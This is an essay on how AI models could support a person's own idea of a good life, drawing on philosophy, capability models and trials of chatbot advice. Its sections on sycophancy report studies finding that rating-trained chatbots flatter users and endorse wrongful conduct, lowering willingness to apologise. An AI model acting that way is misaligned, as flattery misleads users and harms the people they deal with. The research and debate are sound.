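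Even with a good measure of wellbeing, a designer may not know what to change. A video service such as Netflix might need to change its recommendations, its autoplay feature or the targets its executives set. Improving one part of wellbeing can also harm another, for example when a site strengthens users' social connections but reduces their autonomy.

The last difficulty in the paper is that wellbeing changes slowly, while companies adjust their algorithms quickly. Facebook could count comments within hours, but a feed's effect on someone's friendships might take years to appear. By then, the company would have changed the feed many times, and it would be hard to tell which version was responsible.

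## What it means to support a person's own idea of a good life

An assistant that works for one person avoids many of these problems because it can ask her what she wants. But her answer depends on when it asks and what she knows then. Suppose Mara has an audition in three weeks. Late one evening, she asks her assistant to plan eight hours of practice a day and to write to her friend Ana to turn down a weekend away.

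### Four things an assistant could serve

The assistant could serve the request by writing the plan and the message. For most tasks this is all anyone needs. If Mara wants a page of sheet music transposed, her assistant has no reason to wonder whether she really wants it.

The assistant could instead serve what she would want if she were informed. Suppose she has mentioned an ache in her wrist and doesn't know it is an early sign of strain. Practicing eight hours a day would probably stop her from playing at the audition, and if she knew this she would ask for four. The assistant would do better to tell her about the wrist and let her decide than to quietly write a four-hour plan. Once she knows, her request and her informed preference are the same. The assistant has to guess what she would want only when it can't ask, for example when it books lessons for her overnight.

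A third target is the goals Mara endorses on reflection. She may be practising partly out of fear of her father, who wants her to be a soloist. More facts won't remove that fear, so even after hearing about her wrist, she might still want to do the audition and cancel the weekend. Yet in calmer moments she has told the assistant that she wishes she cared less about his approval, and that she wants to play chamber music and keep her friends. Her wish to care less is what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Before writing to Ana, an assistant serving these goals would remind Mara of what she had said. It could still be wrong about which goals she endorses, because she may play down her ambition only when no audition is near.

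Lastly, an assistant could support Mara's capability to choose among different lives. She might wholeheartedly endorse the life of a soloist and still have no income except her father's, no close friend but Ana, and no idea what else a cellist can do for a living. An assistant with this aim would teach her to plan her own practice, tell her about orchestral and teaching jobs, and encourage her to stay in touch with Ana, whichever career she preferred. If it took this aim too far, it would do little to help her become a soloist, because that requires giving up other lives.

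Each step away from the request requires the assistant to infer more. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an extreme version of the second and third targets, "coherent extrapolated volition," in which a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had longer to think. Laukkonen and colleagues, who call for AI that supports "user-authored" flourishing, don't assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. Even one person's wishes may not lead to one, since a better-informed Mara might want different things depending on what she learned first.

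### Aristotle, capabilities and psychological needs

People who want AI to support flourishing often cite Aristotle, but he didn't think that flourishing is whatever a person takes it to be. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that people disagree about what flourishing is, and he argues that those who choose pleasure, wealth or honour are mistaken. He thought nobody would choose to live without friends, so Mara's solitary hours would probably trouble him. Her ambition might trouble him more, because in the *Politics* he recommends that free citizens learn enough music to judge it well, but not train to the standard of professional contests. An assistant that followed Aristotle closely could therefore advise Mara to give up what matters most to her.

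His ethics also gives a reason to leave decisions to Mara. He held that people acquire good character and judgement by practising them, much as they learn an instrument. If an assistant makes all of her decisions for her, however well, she gets no better at making them.

The economist Amartya Sen asked what people are able to do and be. He called these "functionings", and a person's capability is the range of functionings she could achieve. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea into a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, practical reason and play, and argued that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each. Sen refused to fix a list and preferred to leave it to public discussion. On either version, Mara's solitude is not a failure in itself,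 as long as she could have company if she wanted it.

Wachter and colleagues want subsidised AI to serve three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. These come from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. In this theory, Mara can take plenty of advice and still be autonomous, as long as she accepts her motives as her own. The theory claims, as an empirical matter, that people who lack these three things do worse whether or not they care about them. An assistant could use the theory as evidence about what is likely to help Mara. But if the assistant pursued relatedness against her considered wishes, it would be following the psychologists' account of a good life instead of hers.

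### When an AI system benefits someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a formal test of whether an AI system benefits a person. They begin with what she can do:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is a list of functionings, x is a person's resources, s is the condition of her society, and c is her own characteristics, such as strength and skill. The function f is one way of using those resources. For Mara, x includes a cello and a practice app, c includes her technique, and s includes whether the local orchestra admits amateurs. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the lists she could achieve by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.

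London and Heidari then set a minimum for each basic capability, with Nussbaum's ten as their example. Mara's real freedom, Q\*, is the set of options in Q that meet every minimum. The minimums rest on an interest that London and Heidari think everyone shares, in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life, rather than on Mara's own conception of the good life. She may still choose to live below a minimum. Her solitude reflects her values if she practises alone all day when she could have company, but others have a reason to help if she does so because she can't afford the bus fare to a rehearsal.

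Her own values enter through a function v, which scores each option separately on each of her considered goals. Suppose she has two goals and four options:

| Way of living | Playing well | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| A: practises six hours a day alone | 9 | 3 |
| B: practises four hours and joins an amateur orchestra | 7 | 6 |
| C: gives up the cello | 1 | 8 |
| D: practises six hours a day on a bad schedule | 7 | 3 |

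Option D is ruled out because A is better for playing and no worse for friendship. None of the other three beats another on both goals, so A, B and C are the best lives available to Mara. London and Heidari call this set M. They don't add the two columns together, since that would assume that some amount of friendship makes up for any loss of music. Mara chooses among the lives in M.

They propose two conditions that any permissible interaction with her must meet. It must not take away her last option that meets the basic minimums, and for every life in M, it must leave her a life at least as good on all her goals. A system that made A impossible would fail the second condition, because neither B nor C allows her to play at 9. It would fail even if her rating of her life rose from 6 to 7, as the model in the original example predicted.

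A system that meets these conditions isn't necessarily beneficial. An assistant would meaningfully benefit Mara if it found her a quartet to practice with, because that would add a life with scores of 9 and 5, which is better than A, and leave B and C open. Increasing her real freedom would also be a meaningful benefit. London and Heidari contrast meaningful benefit with weak benefit, such as a smart speaker saving its owner from reaching for her phone to play music. Almost any product offers somebody a weak benefit, so a company can easily promise more than users will get. Meaningful help also brings a risk, because if Mara comes to rely on the assistant to keep the quartet going, its faults can damage something central to her life.

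The model mostly serves the goals that people endorse on reflection, while setting a minimum level of capability. London and Heidari call these goals v, and they call the passing preferences people also act on u. Following u is harmless when somebody picks a pencil, but they regard a momentous choice that goes against v as a breakdown in agency. Mara's late-night request for eight hours a day may be such a breakdown.

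But the second condition seems too strict. Suppose a youth orchestra has one place left, and its selection software gives it to Mara's neighbour Ivo when she would otherwise have had it. If playing there was part of one of Mara's best lives, the software has acted impermissibly under this condition, even though someone had to miss out. The model also treats v as fixed. An assistant could gradually talk Mara out of caring about music and still meet both conditions, because all her old options would remain open. London and Heidari leave changes in values to later work, and they don't intend anyone to automate their test. The test is probably most useful for making designers say which goals and options they have in mind when they call a product helpful.

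### Flourishing that users author

Laukkonen and colleagues give more of the decision to users. One person may want an assistant that carries out instructions without comment, and another may choose one that holds her to an ethical code or a long-term aim. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition" by who sets the goal. They compare a good assistant to a lawyer or doctor. A client wants her lawyer to use judgement as well as follow instructions, but the client keeps the final decision. They call this "scaffolded autonomy".

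An assistant can support a person's own idea of a good life without satisfying every preference, since users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. An assistant with a long memory could give a user's lasting projects priority over impulsive requests. Developers could also train models on conversations that run for months, to teach the models when to disagree, defer or step back.

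Laukkonen and colleagues would judge such a system by how the user develops. Mara's assistant might write her practice plans in the first month, but by the third she would write them herself and it would comment on them. Since long studies are hard to run, they suggest looking for early signs, including changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, and a shift from impulsive desires to reflective ones. These signs may well predict flourishing, but the user didn't choose them, and someone who wants her plans written for her for the rest of her life would score badly.

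Users also have less say over the system than the phrase suggests. Developers choose the training data before anyone uses the system, and Laukkonen and colleagues want them to include more examples of considerate behaviour and more ethical ideas from different cultures. They believe this early training shapes much of what a model later does. Mara would therefore choose among versions of a system whose developers had already adopted a view of good conduct.

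The paper adds that people's identities depend on their relationships, and that AI may have to look beyond one user's preferences to the good of families and institutions. That may be right, but the assistant would then be working partly toward aims that aren't Mara's. The paper's remedy is to spread oversight among many communities and institutions, which would limit any one body's power over Mara but wouldn't give her that power.

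### A wellbeing mode that users can choose

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a narrower proposal that a company could adopt without changing its main product. They argue that every provider of large language models should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would turn to this mode for advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions, and providers would keep ordinary training for coding, summaries and other work that users can judge at once. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*, three of the paper's authors lead a three-year project on such systems, with US$3.6 million from the Templeton Foundation.

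The main example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time, and a person comparing single answers would probably prefer it to one that is harder to hear. But repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the likely truth, and training that evaluates each answer separately never penalises that effect.

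In the proposed mode, the user picks one of three roles for the assistant. As a concierge, Mara's assistant would write the eight-hour plan. As a collaborator, it would ask what she has to prepare and work out the hours with her. As a coach, it might object that eight hours a day conflicts with her goal of playing without injury. Whenever it objects, it must briefly give a reason based on her stated goals or on evidence. She can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

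The assistant would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as lost sleep, growing distress or dependence on it for ordinary decisions. It would usually respond by slowing down, pointing out the pattern and asking whether she wants it to take a different role. In more serious cases, it would suggest outside support.

Training such a mode is difficult because the results arrive late. If Mara feels better about a decision a month afterwards, developers have to work out which of fifty replies helped. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal:

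- Raters score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. This is the cheapest method, but researchers would have to check that the features really predict better outcomes.
- A second model predicts from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out, and training rewards replies that improve the prediction.
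- Developers compare whole conversations and favour those that led to less regret or greater clarity. This measures the outcome most directly and costs the most, because somebody has to follow users over time.

In the second method, if a reply raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 0.4 to 0.6, training can reward it with 0.2 at once, in addition to whatever reward comes at the end. If designers set the prediction to zero when the conversation is over, these extra rewards, and the penalties for replies that lower the prediction, add up to the same total whatever the assistant says. They therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best overall. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

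Critics could object that following people's lives for training data is too noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept the difficulty and propose that users opt in to sharing a minimal amount of data. They point out that companies already train on engagement and similar proxies, that this also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. They argue that adding a coach button to an existing chatbot wouldn't be enough, because a model trained for approval would keep drifting back towards agreement. They concede that an opt-in mode doesn't entirely remove paternalism, because labels and default settings still steer people.

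Anderson and colleagues would also add limits on harm to other people and on the erosion of shared facts, so the mode wouldn't serve only the user. These limits may be sensible, but a provider would have to tell users about them to be as open about the mode's aims as the paper requires.

The paper reports no test of a finished mode, and two problems seem likely. People who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. Reducing regret is also a risky target, because an assistant can do it by lowering someone's hopes. If it persuaded Mara never to audition, she might have little to regret. The paper also lists progress towards stated goals as an outcome, but this would guard against the problem only as long as Mara kept her goals.

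### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published rules that partly address this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (April 2025 version) describes the company's assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and says the company aims to "maximize users' autonomy" where this is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) says models should help users "make their own best decisions". Models should try to understand users' goals and give critical feedback when appropriate, without steering users with an agenda. Mara's assistant could therefore tell her that the plan is bad and then write it.

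OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that users or developers can change, since no default suits everyone. Users may be able to change the rule against flattery, which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among the user-level rules of the February 2025 version. A user who wants only praise for her playing might then get it, which respects her request more than the goals she holds on reflection. In 2026, OpenAI added that it wants answers to benefit the user, not to maximise revenue or keep her on the site when that does her no good.

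Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude gives wellbeing a more direct role by telling the model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as her right to decide. It accepts the kinds of reliance on the model that a person would "endorse on reflection", which is almost word for word the third target. Claude should teach Mara to plan for herself if she has said she wants to learn, and write the plan for her if that is all she wants.

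The two policies would probably lead to similar answers about the wrist, but they might differ over Ana. A model that gives weight to Mara's flourishing has more reason to mention, unasked, that she keeps cancelling on her friend than a model whose first aim is to maximise her autonomy. The second model could still bring it up as part of understanding her goals. Neither company's wording specifies how often a model can make such a remark before it becomes nagging.

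In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI introduces separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 because it considers their developmental needs different from those of adults. London and Heidari similarly restrict their model to adults who are competent to make their own decisions. But adults can also have values that formed in circumstances they didn't choose.

### People who want little because they have had little

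Lena left school at thirteen to keep house for her brothers. She rates her life 8 out of 10 and asks her AI assistant only for quicker recipes. An assistant that supports her own idea of a good life will give her the recipes, but she may ask for nothing else because she learned to want no more than she could get.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what is available through a process that the person neither notices nor controls. The title refers to the fable in which a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Sen argued that people deprived for long enough learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their happiness and their desires both hide how badly off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent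 health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for years and accepted it as normal that men moved on to better-paid work closed to women.

Adaptation affects three of the four targets. Lena asks for recipes. More information may not help, because she may already know about the evening classes in town and feel they are not for people like her. When she reflects, she judges her wishes by values she formed in the same circumstances. An assistant that learns from her past behaviour could make matters worse by offering her only more recipes. A council that relied on her rating of 8 would miss the problem too.

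Some adaptation is healthy, though. Elster distinguished the fox's self-deception from deliberately fitting one's desires to what is possible. A cellist who permanently injures her hand and learns to love teaching hasn't deceived herself. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has warned that people can use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss disabled people who say their lives go well. Contentment with an unusual or restricted life is therefore weak evidence that a person's judgement has gone wrong.

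Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), adds that people who seem to accept bad treatment often know it is bad and are choosing the best option they have. Lena may keep house because her brothers' wages pay for her daughter's schooling. In that case the problem is her poor options rather than her values, and an assistant that tried to change her attitude would be addressing the wrong problem. The assistant can find out why she keeps house only by talking to her.

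The capability approach offers the most convincing reply, which is to widen people's options and then respect what they choose. By London and Heidari's definition, an interaction that raises Lena's real freedom benefits her even if it does nothing for her present plans. Her assistant could mention the evening class and the grant that would pay for it, without pressing her. If she could easily go and still preferred her kitchen, her choice would be much better evidence of her values than it is now.

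This reply requires a list of basic capabilities, and someone other than Lena has to write it. Nussbaum accepted this and kept her list short and general. She wanted governments to guarantee people the chance to live in these ways without making them do so. The list still goes beyond Lena's own idea of a good life, so an assistant that uses it is no longer guided by her views alone. That seems acceptable if the assistant is telling her about a class, but it would be much harder to justify if the assistant stopped giving her recipes.

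Lena may also know about an option and still be unable to take it. She may need an evening bus, and brothers who will cook their own dinner. In London and Heidari's terms, an assistant can add to her resources and skills, but it can do much less about the conditions of the society she lives in.

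## What studies of chatbots show about serving the user

Mara can already ask a commercial chatbot for advice, and its developers have trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers. If such chatbots made their users' lives better, that would be strong evidence for serving people one at a time. The trials so far don't show that they do. But people can approve of an answer that doesn't help them, so the results are evidence against serving users by giving them answers they approve of, and much weaker evidence about other ways of serving them.

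### Why training rewards approval

Suppose Mara cancels on her friend Ana for the third time, because of an audition, and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. The chatbot could assure her that anyone would have done the same, or it could point out that Ana may by now expect to come last and suggest calling her. Raters give the first answer 6 out of 7 and the second 5. The second answer would leave the friendship in better shape a month later, but nobody asks Mara about it then. The training data contain only the ratings, so training makes answers like the first more common.

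Anderson and colleagues, who propose the opt-in wellbeing mode, add that companies have commercial reasons to leave things this way. Usage-based prices and customer retention targets reward longer conversations, even when shorter ones would be better for the user. They also cite press reports of people who mentioned lost sleep or asked for a sanity check during very long conversations, while the chatbot stayed just as enthusiastic. Such reports can't show how common the problem is. A company that tries to fix it may annoy its customers, since users have complained both about overly affirming models and, later, about a model that became cold.

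Experiments support the claim that people prefer approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated approving answers about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than disapproving ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled versions of a chatbot: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Neither team retrained a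 model on these ratings, so the claim that such ratings lead to flattery in commercial chatbots is an inference, though a plausible one given how developers use ratings.

Commercial models seem to endorse what users do more than people would. Cheng's team compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the asker had done or planned, the team found that human advisers endorsed it 39 per cent of the time and that the models did so 48 per cent more, on average.

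Two other figures from the same work are harder to interpret. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. But each model had to pick one of two verdicts (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, in a preprint of the same title), so random choice would have favoured the writer about half the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of statements about lies, forgery and other harmful acts, but this figure excludes answers without a clear verdict, which left only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements for a typical model. The pattern held when the researchers counted the unclear answers in other ways. According to the preprint, the tests took place between March and August 2025 on models including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so newer models may behave differently.

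### Whether advice leaves people better off

The largest trial of personal advice took place in the UK in July 2025. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests. About 95 per cent of the participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

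Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The model also offered suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5 per cent of them said they had followed these. People followed weighty advice about as readily as trivial advice, and even 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems said they had acted on it. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice much less often when the AI system justified it badly.

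Luettgau's team combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, social life and work into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. The trial was large enough for this result to make any sizeable advantage over chatting about hobbies unlikely. Between 6 and 8 per cent of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questions for depression or anxiety, and the rate was similar in every group.

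People who followed the advice did improve more than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group, where the difference was if anything larger. The advice therefore may not have caused the difference. Someone who is ready to change her life may both take up a suggestion and feel better for other reasons. She may also tell researchers what she thinks they hope to hear.

Half of those who discussed a problem talked to a version of GPT-4o that had information about them, including their questionnaire answers and the details of their problem. They followed its advice slightly more often than people whose chatbot had no such information (77.7 per cent of the time compared with 73.6), and their wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. It was still no higher than the hobby group's. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the information made up for the discomfort of discussing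 a problem and did not produce a real improvement. Even so, the small effect was encouraging, and this is the closest any of these trials came to testing an assistant with knowledge of its user.

The trial doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because every participant talked to one. Twenty minutes is also a short time in which to change a career or a marriage. The researchers screened every message for harmful advice before participants saw it, which an ordinary chatbot might not do. The screen caught very little, though. Without it, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

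### What approval does to other relationships

A chatbot that tells Mara she was right about Ana also affects Ana. Cheng's team tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each participant's actions as either reasonable or unacceptable.

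After the real conversations, people who had heard approval rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approval. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted it more, but approval changed their judgement of the dispute about as much as when participants thought the reply came from AI.

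Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions straight after one session. The "dependence" in their title refers mainly to participants' stated likelihood of using the model again, which was about 13 per cent higher after approval. They did not observe whether anyone formed a habit. Their experiments also had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from a chatbot that scolded people into apologising. The team tried neutral answers, but participants often took them as approval. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

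These experiments didn't measure anybody's wellbeing. If Mara fails to apologise, Ana loses first, and Mara loses only if the friendship suffers. The findings therefore bear mostly on whose interests an assistant should consider. Someone who thinks it should consider only the user's interests could accept all the findings and still ask for evidence that users end up worse off.

Ibrahim's team looked for such evidence over three weeks in early 2026. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal matters. Ordinary instructions left some approving language in the neutral version's answers, so the researchers added a second step to remove it.

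By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. Both groups felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The researchers think satisfaction falls because feeling understood at once by a chatbot makes an ordinary friend seem like hard work by comparison. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand the same problem would take slightly more effort.

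A difference of 0.19 points is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the trial's main outcomes. The three chatbots didn't differ in their effect on how good or bad people felt in general. The researchers also made it more likely that they would find a difference by choosing situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Ruan and colleagues note that although the trial had a group without a chatbot, it mainly compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for making chatbots less flattering than for avoiding them.

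Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style is unlikely to be enough, since most will choose flattery. That is a problem for any opt-in mode. But their participants chose after three exchanges with each version and did not know about the effect on social satisfaction. People might choose differently if they knew.

### Longer use and loneliness

Some studies have found that talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness for a while. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for a month. They assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

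After four weeks, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers can't say whether ChatGPT caused either change, and they mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Comparisons between the versions are more informative. For the same amount of daily use, people with a voice chatbot ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than freely chosen ones, but less dependent.

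People with the expressive voice used their chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, while people with text used theirs for 4.4. If the voice led people to talk longer, comparing only people who used their chatbots equally leaves out part of its effect. That comparison may also match keen text users with unenthusiastic voice users, who could differ in other ways.

In the result that sounds most worrying, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely or sociable they had been at the start. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use it more, and they say they can't establish causation from this result. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week, for example, may talk to a chatbot more because she has become lonely.

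A longer study, of companion chatbots, raises the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. According to its title, sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. A year is a much better period for studying friendships than three weeks. Yet 63 per cent of the original group didn't come back, and users who were doing well may have been more or less likely to return than the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction works only if they modelled correctly who drops out. They also didn't assign people to use the service, so they can't rule out that some users turned to a companion because they were already losing touch with friends.

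### Why a score for answers is not enough

Following people for a year is expensive, and developers would like a test they can run in an afternoon. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, by Hilliard and colleagues (2025), is one attempt. It scores a model's answers on seven dimensions of flourishing, so a developer can see, for example, whether the model answers questions about money more carefully than questions about relationships.

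It doesn't measure effects on Mara's life. A model might answer her request for a practice plan with sound remarks about rest, friendship and purpose, and score well on each, but she might skip to the timetable at the bottom. A blunter answer with a lower score might persuade her to ring Ana. Scoring answers separately also doesn't detect the harm of repeated reassurance. Ruan and colleagues accept that answers can be scored this way, but point out that such work doesn't yet connect the scores to social outcomes.

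Experts can rate a chatbot's advice highly even when it does users little good. In two studies with 210 participants, *When AI Gives Advice* asked experts to compare chatbots' advice with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the chatbots higher overall, including on effectiveness and warmth, and preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. In the British trial, however, GPT-4o's advice left people no better off than a chat about hobbies. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions and the judges were different, but a developer who had seen only the experts' rankings would probably have expected a better result for users.

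Researchers could test the benchmark by randomly assigning people to high-scoring or low-scoring models and checking months later whether the first group was doing better. Until someone does this, a rising score shows only that answers are getting closer to the benchmark designers' idea of good advice. The designers also chose the seven dimensions, so a company that trained a model to score well would adopt their view of flourishing instead of its users' own.

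### What follows for the two aims

The trials give developers a good reason to stop treating approval as a sign of benefit. People liked the flattering chatbot best, but it had no added effect on their general mood and slightly lowered their satisfaction with other people. All the trials used GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, so a newer model might flatter less or give better advice. But training would still encourage flattery as long as developers relied on ratings of single answers.

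None of the trials included a chatbot that aimed to raise a measure of wellbeing, so they don't show that one would have done better. An advocate of the population aim might still take these results as a reason to let such a measure guide AI systems, since people evidently choose things that don't help them. But the trials also suggest that the choice of measure would matter a great deal. In Ibrahim's trial, a measure of participants' general mood would have shown no difference between the sycophantic and neutral versions, while a measure of how people felt straight after each conversation would have favoured the sycophantic one. Facebook's change of metric went wrong in a similar way.

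The results also don't count against helping people with their considered goals. When Mara likes an answer, she isn't necessarily expressing a goal she would endorse on reflection. None of the trials tested an assistant that asked people what they wanted from their lives, remembered it and disagreed when they strayed from it. The challenging version in Ibrahim's trial disagreed because it was instructed to find flaws in the user's reasoning, whatever the user's goals were.

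A trial that could help to choose between the aims would have to vary both whose wellbeing counts and who defines it. Four groups would do this, shown here with Mara's request for eight hours of practice a day and a message cancelling her weekend with Ana:

| | The assistant serves people's stated goals | The assistant raises ratings of life from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user counts | It reminds Mara that she wanted to avoid injury and keep her friends, then does as she decides | It urges Mara to take the weekend off if it predicts a higher rating for her |
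| Everyone affected counts equally | It weighs Mara's goals against Ana's and suggests another date | It favours whichever plan has the highest predicted total for Mara, Ana and anyone else affected |

A fifth group would use a chatbot trained for approval, and a sixth would use none. The trial should last at least a year and follow some of the participants' friends and relatives, to capture effects on people like Ana. People's ratings of their lives vary so much that each group would need about 3,000 people for a difference of 0.1 points between two groups to be twice its standard error. Recording everyone's rating at the start would reduce that number somewhat.

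The researchers would need to record both life ratings and progress towards people's own goals, since using only one measure would favour the assistants designed to raise it. They could then tell participants how each group had fared and ask which assistant they would want to keep. If the assistants in the left-hand column also produced the higher life ratings, an advocate of the population aim would have a practical reason to build them. If those in the right-hand column raised ratings and people still wanted to keep them after seeing the results, there would be much less reason to worry about imposing a measure on people. The hardest result to act on would be higher ratings from an assistant that most people then refused to keep, because the two sides would still disagree about whether anyone should override the refusal, even though they accepted the findings.

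## When improving someone's life overrides their choice

A designer who kept an assistant running after its user had refused it, because it raised her rating of her life, would be acting paternalistically. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his analysis, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something when three conditions hold:

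- The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X does it without Y's consent.
- X does it only because X believes it will make Y better off, or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Suppose Mara's practice app stops after four hours a day and she can't turn the limit off. If the company added the limit to protect her wrist and didn't ask her, it acted paternalistically. If it added the limit because neighbours complained or because it feared a lawsuit, it did not act paternalistically, even though the limit is the same. A company can also act without Mara's consent by acting without her knowledge, for example by running the app's clock fast so that four hours looks like five.

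Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to define. He asks whether a wife limits her husband's liberty by hiding her sleeping pills from him because he may be suicidal, and leaves the question open. Much of what AI systems do is similarly hard to classify.

Paternalists also disagree about how far they may go. Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knew about the danger and was acting voluntarily. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. A soft paternalist could therefore lock Mara's app only until she had read about wrist strain.

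People also disagree about whether paternalism may override a person's ends or only her means. If Mara wants above all to play at her audition, practising eight hours a day is a poor means, because an injury would probably keep her away, so someone who accepts paternalism about means could stop her. But she might prefer two brilliant years on the cello to forty ordinary ones, and only someone who accepts paternalism about ends could override that preference. A system that gets her to give up the cello for a predicted rating of 7 interferes with her ends, unless a high rating was her goal. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, similarly asks whether a person is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook or by a wholly external one. He includes her "true" or "ideal" self in her own outlook, which could give a system a lot of freedom if its developers decide what that self is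 like.

### Informing, setting defaults, persuading and refusing

Mara's AI assistant could influence her without locking anything, by telling her that the ache in her wrist may be an early sign of strain. This doesn't interfere with her choice and probably improves it. But information can also make people worse off. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) cites research in which some people would pay not to receive reports on their home energy use. In another study, the average person would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warning labels on sugary drinks. If Mara has read about her wrist and asks the assistant to drop the subject, repeating the warning every morning starts to pressure her.

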